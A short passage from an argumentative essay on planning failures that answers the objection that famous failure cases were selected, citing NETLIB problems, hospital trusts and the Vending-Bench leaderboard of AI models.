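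The third objection is that the famous cases were selected because they failed. Refineries and airlines solve optimisation problems every day, but their successes get little attention. The famous cases therefore can't show how often planning fails, and they probably make it look worse than it is. They can still show how a failure happens, which is all that the argument from cause requires. Some of the evidence also comes from samples that weren't chosen for their failures, such as the NETLIB problems and the English hospital trusts. Press reports on AI also favour odd failures, such as a shop full of candles, over ordinary successes, such as a café that sells coffee. The Vending-Bench leaderboard is a safer guide because it ranks 63 models from best to worst.
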